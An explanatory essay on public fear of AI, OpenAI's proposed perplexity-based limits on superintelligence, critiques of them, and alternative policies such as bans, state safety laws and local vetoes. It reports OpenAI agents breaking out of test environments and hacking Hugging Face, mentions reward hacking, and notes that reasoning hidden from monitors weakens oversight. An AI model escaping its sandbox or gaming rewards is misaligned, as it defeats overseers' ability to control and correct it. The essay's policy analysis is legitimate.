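AI executives have warned of catastrophe for years. After the April attack, Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* collected examples in reply to Altman's request that people "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he compared the effort to build superhuman AI with the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs.

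People have good reason to take Altman's warnings about AI seriously, because companies seldom exaggerate the dangers of their own products. Critics reply that calling AI enormously dangerous also advertises it as powerful. Either way, people who fear AI after hearing these warnings have not misunderstood him.

How much the warnings contributed is harder to establish. The one big jump in concern in Pew's long series came in 2023, the year of the extinction statement but also the first full year of ChatGPT, so the timing doesn't show how much of the rise came from the warnings and how much from the technology.

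The warnings don't explain the later rise in opposition to data centres. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Altman and Amodei had both softened their warnings about jobs. Amodei, who once said AI could replace half of white-collar jobs, had begun to call it a multiplier of jobs, and Altman said this year that a "jobs apocalypse" was unlikely. Opposition kept growing anyway. Activists held 142 demonstrations in 42 states in July alone, according to a Reuters count that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

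Events also made the old warnings harder to dismiss. In July, OpenAI models taking a security test broke out of their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At Dreamforce, Altman called it the worst accident OpenAI had seen. However well the company explained it, an accurate account would have alarmed people.

### What critics say and how the industry answers

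The Next Web's article on Altman's Bloomberg interview objected that calling the problem a communications failure "is itself a communications strategy". That description directs attention to what companies say and away from what they build. The article also pointed to limits that no explanation can remove. Denmark's grid operator paused new connections in March, when about 60 gigawatts of projects were waiting and the country's peak demand was about 7 gigawatts. Osmonbekov reported that companies had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts in Texas, more than five times the state's record demand.

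Platformer's criticism was more about power than wording. Altman had written in April that the democratic process should remain "more powerful than companies". Its columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, agreed but argued that OpenAI had fought attempts to regulate it. OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill, which the governor vetoed, and to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded it from liability for some serious harms if it published safety reports and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly.

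Lobbying is legal, and a company can have sound objections to a particular bill. But these decisions were about who makes the rules, so people who learned of them could reasonably trust OpenAI less, and different messaging would not change what the company had done.

After the attack on Altman's home, some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring violence, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Heated language can do harm, and a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre shows that executives are not the only people in danger. But the accusation is a weak answer to critics who rejected violence and whose fears resemble Altman's own published warnings.

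Others in the industry want a more cheerful message. In an April memo quoted by Platformer, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic had built its story on "fear, restriction" and the idea that an elite should control AI. "Our positive message will win over time," she wrote. In November, voters backed the opponents of data centres in nearly every local contest.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still gave much the same answer just after polling day. Asked at a Wall Street Journal conference about winning candidates who had promised moratoriums, he said OpenAI needed "to do a better job of really communicating" why data centres can benefit communities. He compared data centres to a sugar beet factory near his childhood home in North Dakota, which smelled terrible but created a lot of jobs. *OpenAI, Meta Float Post-Midterm PR Strategy* (Shultz, 2026) called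 this condescending, because it implies that people would agree with the industry if they were better informed.

That is slightly unfair to Brockman, who also mentioned a real benefit, the free school meals that OpenAI is paying for in Georgia. But the factory is a poor comparison because data centres offer few jobs once construction ends. A town might put up with a bad smell for a few hundred steady jobs but not for 50.

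Brockman also said that AI could make death "a choice" and predicted significant progress in curing disease over the next 12 to 18 months. Shultz thought that promises like these put off even people who enjoy using ChatGPT. If the cures arrive by the spring of 2028, when that period ends, pollsters will be able to see whether a tangible benefit makes people more willing to live near a data centre.

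## What would it take to answer the fear of losing control over the future?

Answering the fear of losing control would take several measures, because people who have it fear different things. Some fear that AI systems will escape human direction. Some fear that a few companies or governments will use AI to gain power over everyone else. Others fear that ordinary people will lose their say over their work and the places where they live. Altman's proposals deal mainly with AI escaping human direction. His main proposal is an agreed limit on how capable AI may become, but it does not yet specify what the limit is, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for exceeding it.

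### What people might lose

Each of these losses could happen without the others. A superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, might obey its owner perfectly. It would then be under human control, but its owner would be enormously powerful. If thousands of companies each ran such a system, perhaps no single company would dominate, but the systems together could still do things that nobody intended. Workers can lose their say to ordinary software, such as a program that sets the pace in a warehouse, even if its engineers understand it completely.

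The remedies differ too. Keeping AI under human direction requires technical methods for monitoring and correcting it, and time to develop them. Preventing domination requires rules about who may own and use the most powerful systems, and who can overrule the owners. People keep a say through votes, contracts and the ability to refuse.

Altman's phrase at Semafor, "agency and control and voice", could cover all of this. More people seem to fear dependence on AI than catastrophe. In October's Ipsos poll, nearly twice as many respondents saw a high risk of people becoming unable to make decisions without AI as saw a high risk of extinction.

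### Altman's answers

Altman has said most about AI escaping human direction. On 18 November, two days after the Semafor event, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke at The New York Times's DealBook Summit. Altman said that people in Silicon Valley increasingly discuss gradually handing decisions to AI, and some want this to happen. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he and Brockman agree that this would be a "terrible idea", but differ over the risks and the steps needed to prevent it. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported that Altman presented their disagreement as a debate between two people with the same aim.

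Altman said at the summit that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. An accident could happen even without a rogue machine. News From The States reported his worry that people could come to rely on AI without noticing, and that society could "veer in a sort of strange direction" even if nobody meant any harm. His example was young people who let ChatGPT make major decisions for them. He thought it would be dangerous for everyone to live as an AI advised, even if its advice was better than a human therapist's.

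Deliberately handing control to AI would be an ordinary political or business decision. A government could let a fairly simple AI system decide who receives benefits, and a bank could let one decide who gets a loan. A limit on how capable AI may become would not prevent either decision.

Altman answers concerns about concentrated power mostly by pointing to competition and wide use of AI. In September 2025 he said he had once worried about AI concentrating influence in a few corporations but now expected widespread adoption to make many people more capable (Fortune, 2025). A year later, at the G20 gathering in Chapel Hill, he said of OpenAI, "We do not want to be the only company" (Allen, 2026, *Axios interview*).

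Altman was firmer in an interview with Politico in early October. He said some people think AI is so dangerous that only one lab should control it and distribute the benefits. He called that "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). According to Slashdot, he also saw "a lot of daylight" between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced models.

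People can use a powerful tool without having control over it. Altman acknowledged in the 2025 interview that he and OpenAI's board make the final decisions about how ChatGPT should behave. "The person you should hold accountable is me," he said. He wants its rules to reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views, but somebody has to choose the weights. Users who dislike the result can go to another company or ask a government to step in, but they can't vote Altman out.

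In the Politico interview, Altman also said that the world should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, and that he would not give these up for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He excluded the worst risks from this trade-off, such as a serious loss of control to AI. Societies accept similar trade-offs for cars and the internet. But somebody who loses their savings to an AI-assisted scam suffers for benefits that mostly go to other people, much as a data centre's neighbours do. The trade-off would be fairer if AI companies compensated the victims, or if voters had agreed to the risk.

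Altman has offered least to people who fear losing their say over work and community. In Chapel Hill he said that people should be "at the center of the economy and society and global decision-making". An accountant whose firm will soon need half as many accountants would want to know how he plans to do that. OpenAI's compact promises to consult communities but doesn't give them a right to refuse.

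### How the proposed limits would work

Altman and Brockman published their main proposal on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that people might be unable to control even "perfectly aligned" AI, whose goals match what people intend, if it was vastly beyond human understanding. Similarly, a patient may be unable to judge even an honest surgeon's decisions.

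Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on a capability threshold, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing it. The companies could raise the threshold as safety methods improved and as people became more capable, since it limits AI's lead over humans. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

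That test is likely to get harder to pass. Developers now monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works on a problem. At the DealBook Summit, Brockman said monitoring would need new technology. InternetUA explained that stronger systems can increasingly do complex tasks without writing out their steps, which leaves less for people to read.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity measures the outcome of pretraining, the first of two main stages in building a chatbot. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the developers' software rewards good results.

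Suppose a model has to predict four words in a row, and it gives the words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The first word is as surprising as one coin toss landing heads, and the last is as surprising as four heads in a row. The surprise is therefore 1, 2, 3 and 4 "bits", or 2.5 on average. That average is called the loss. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the two measures are:

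loss = −(log₂ p₁ + … + log₂ p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = 2^loss

The perplexity here is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 5.7 equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreed limit would stop companies from going below a set level without showing their safeguards.

A model that can reliably predict the next line of a working computer program must have learned a good deal about programming. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of learning to predict text. He published OpenAI's own scores on 22 November, although they show competitors where the company stands. The scores show rapid improvement in the latest models, so AI companies could pass a threshold while still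 negotiating it.

### Is perplexity a good yardstick?

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit: it leaves out much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

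OpenAI's own figures support the first criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop at about GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. The limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5, a larger model with stronger pretraining, but OpenAI's other models would not have reached the limit until GPT-5.3, when pretraining began to improve quickly again.

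A company could game the limit fairly easily by ending pretraining just short of it and teaching the model the rest during reinforcement learning, where perplexity doesn't count. This could make AI harder to control as well as harder to measure, because a model trained on rewards can learn to earn them in ways its developers never intended.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Different models split text into pieces of different sizes, and perplexity is usually an average per piece. If one model splits a page into 100 pieces with 2 bits of surprise each, and another splits it into 125 pieces with 1.6 bits each, both predict the page equally well, with 200 bits in total, but their perplexities are 4 and about 3. Companies could solve this by counting bits per character. They would also need to use the same unpublished test text, because a model that had trained on the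 text would do unfairly well. An outside body could keep the text secret and run the test at each company.

A deeper problem is that perplexity can't measure AI's lead over people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which was far less capable than a person at most other work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of superintelligence research, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Companies would therefore have to choose the threshold another way, probably by testing what models can do, and then use perplexity to estimate how close the next model is to it.

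Perplexity could work well in that narrower role. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as limits based on loss "and other measurements", so OpenAI was not relying on perplexity alone. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural metric for many possible ways to slow AI development. Mowshowitz would start by comparing each company's new models with its own earlier ones, which avoids most of the problems of comparison.

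Others would limit the work that goes into AI instead of measuring the result. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They would count unclear cases towards the limit, because companies will try to relabel their work. Such a limit would cover reinforcement learning, but it would loosen as companies learn to do more with the same computing power. Anthropic, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, began publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These figures relate more closely to who is in control, but they are harder to define than perplexity.

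### Can AI companies police themselves?

OpenAI's post doesn't say what the first limit would be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh, since OpenAI presented the post as a starting point, but it is accurate for now because the proposal doesn't require any company to change what it does.

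OpenAI has a partial reply. The post says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and Altman has said outside testers will get the same access as staff. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations on similar terms. Outside testers can catch a company that misreports its scores, which would make a voluntary agreement much more credible.

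But the company still controls what the testers can publish. METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR had the right to disclose the existence of the redactions. Even so, the public has to take the conclusions largely on trust. A government inspector could see the same evidence without the company's permission.

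Critics also ask why OpenAI keeps building something it describes as so dangerous. In a September interview, Altman told Allen that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon. OpenAI's agents repeatedly broke out of test environments in 2026. California's attorney general counted at least 80 incidents and wants a court to make the company prevent more.

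OpenAI gives two main reasons for continuing. It expects AI to bring large benefits, including better defences against hackers who already use advanced models. It also argues that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one will take the lead. The argument about rivals is reasonable, but every company can make it, and none will stop if they all do, so it is a better argument for binding rules than for carrying on.

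OpenAI has made some sacrifices for caution. It suspended work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped, a decision it says came "at a real competitive cost". Brockman said the company temporarily moved a quarter of its engineers who work on live products to safety work after the summer's break-in at Hugging Face. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control it. However, OpenAI made each of these decisions itself and could reverse any of them.

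The proposal does not directly address concentrated power. OpenAI's post says that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". A shared limit might make power less concentrated, because smaller rivals could catch up while the leaders waited at the threshold. But if only the richest companies can afford the safeguards needed to pass it, only they will have the most powerful AI. Even if ten companies had superintelligence, almost everyone else would still be without it.

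### What others propose

Several other proposals would at least partly remove decisions about AI from the companies' control. The table shows which fears each would address.

| Proposal | AI escaping human direction | Power in few hands | Losing a say over work and community |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits | Yes, if somebody enforces them | No | No |
| Federal ban or pause | Yes, within the United States | Partly | Partly |
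| State safety laws | Partly, through reports and audits | Very little | Very little |
| Public ownership | Only if the government is careful | Shifts power to the government | Partly, through elections |
| Shared income | No | Very little | Partly, over work |
| Local vetoes | No | No | Yes over construction, no over work |

#### A federal ban or pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason thinks the definitions are broad enough to cover systems people already use. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI (recursive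 self-improvement). Kaplan also wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, so at least one leading company shares part of Casar's aim.

A ban would address the fear of escape more directly than anything else on the list, because nobody can lose control of a system that doesn't exist. It would also stop American companies from gaining any power superintelligence might bring. The new department would gain power instead, though it would answer to elected politicians. The main weakness is that the law would not bind developers in other countries. Altman told Fortune that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules, and a ban would need that cooperation even more than his own proposal does. A ban would also do little for people losing work to existing AI.

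The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want strict AI laws, but that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Londono's employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, favours light regulation and hopes the deadlock will lead to it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also asked Congress for binding rules on every leading developer, but Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that there was little enthusiasm outside his company.

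#### State safety laws

States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

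These laws supply some of the enforcement that OpenAI's proposal lacks, though they don't limit how capable AI may become. California requires a developer to follow the safety rules it publishes. If OpenAI wrote a perplexity limit into its rules, the state could seek a penalty when the company broke it. OpenAI could still loosen the limit later, as long as it published the change and its reasons. The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York's $1 million fine is 0.005% of what OpenAI plans to spend on its campus in Georgia.

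Congress could also take these powers away. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state AI laws for three years. A single national standard would be simpler for companies. But people would lose protections that their state legislatures had passed, and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

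#### Public ownership and shared income

A government could own leading AI systems. Voters could then remove the people in charge, which they can't do at OpenAI. But people also fear a government that has the most powerful AI and no rivals, particularly if it used AI for surveillance or to stay in office. Public ownership would be safer on a smaller scale. SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California. CalCompute would let researchers and small companies do some work without renting from the largest firms, but it would not give the public any control over those firms.

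Sharing the income is a different idea, and Altman proposed a version of it in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all American adults. A company worth $1 trillion would contribute $25 billion in shares a year, a little under $100 for each adult. If nobody sold any shares, citizens would together own about 22% of the company after ten years. Altman also proposed a similar tax on land.

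Money gives people some say over their work, because savings make it easier to refuse a bad job, but it gives them much less say over AI. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but the dividend doesn't let them decide where companies drill. Shares can carry votes, but 22% is a minority, and millions of small shareholders rarely act together. A household that lived on such payments would also depend on the success of the companies it might want to restrain.

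The public could instead help write the rules that AI follows. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. This gave ordinary people more direct influence over a model's behaviour than owning shares would. But Anthropic chose to run the experiment and was free to ignore the answers, so the participants could only advise it.

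#### Local vetoes and agreements at work

Local votes on data centres are the only measure here that ordinary people have used successfully on a large scale. A town that rejects a data centre regains control over its land, water and noise, but not over the models, because the company can train them somewhere else. If enough places refused, they could slow AI development, but a shortage of electricity is already slowing it more than voters are.

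A veto over construction also does nothing for people whose main worry is their job. Workers have had more success through contracts. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days. Its new contract let writers refuse to use AI and required studios to tell them when material they were given was AI-generated. The union restricted how employers could use AI without needing to limit the technology itself. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union.
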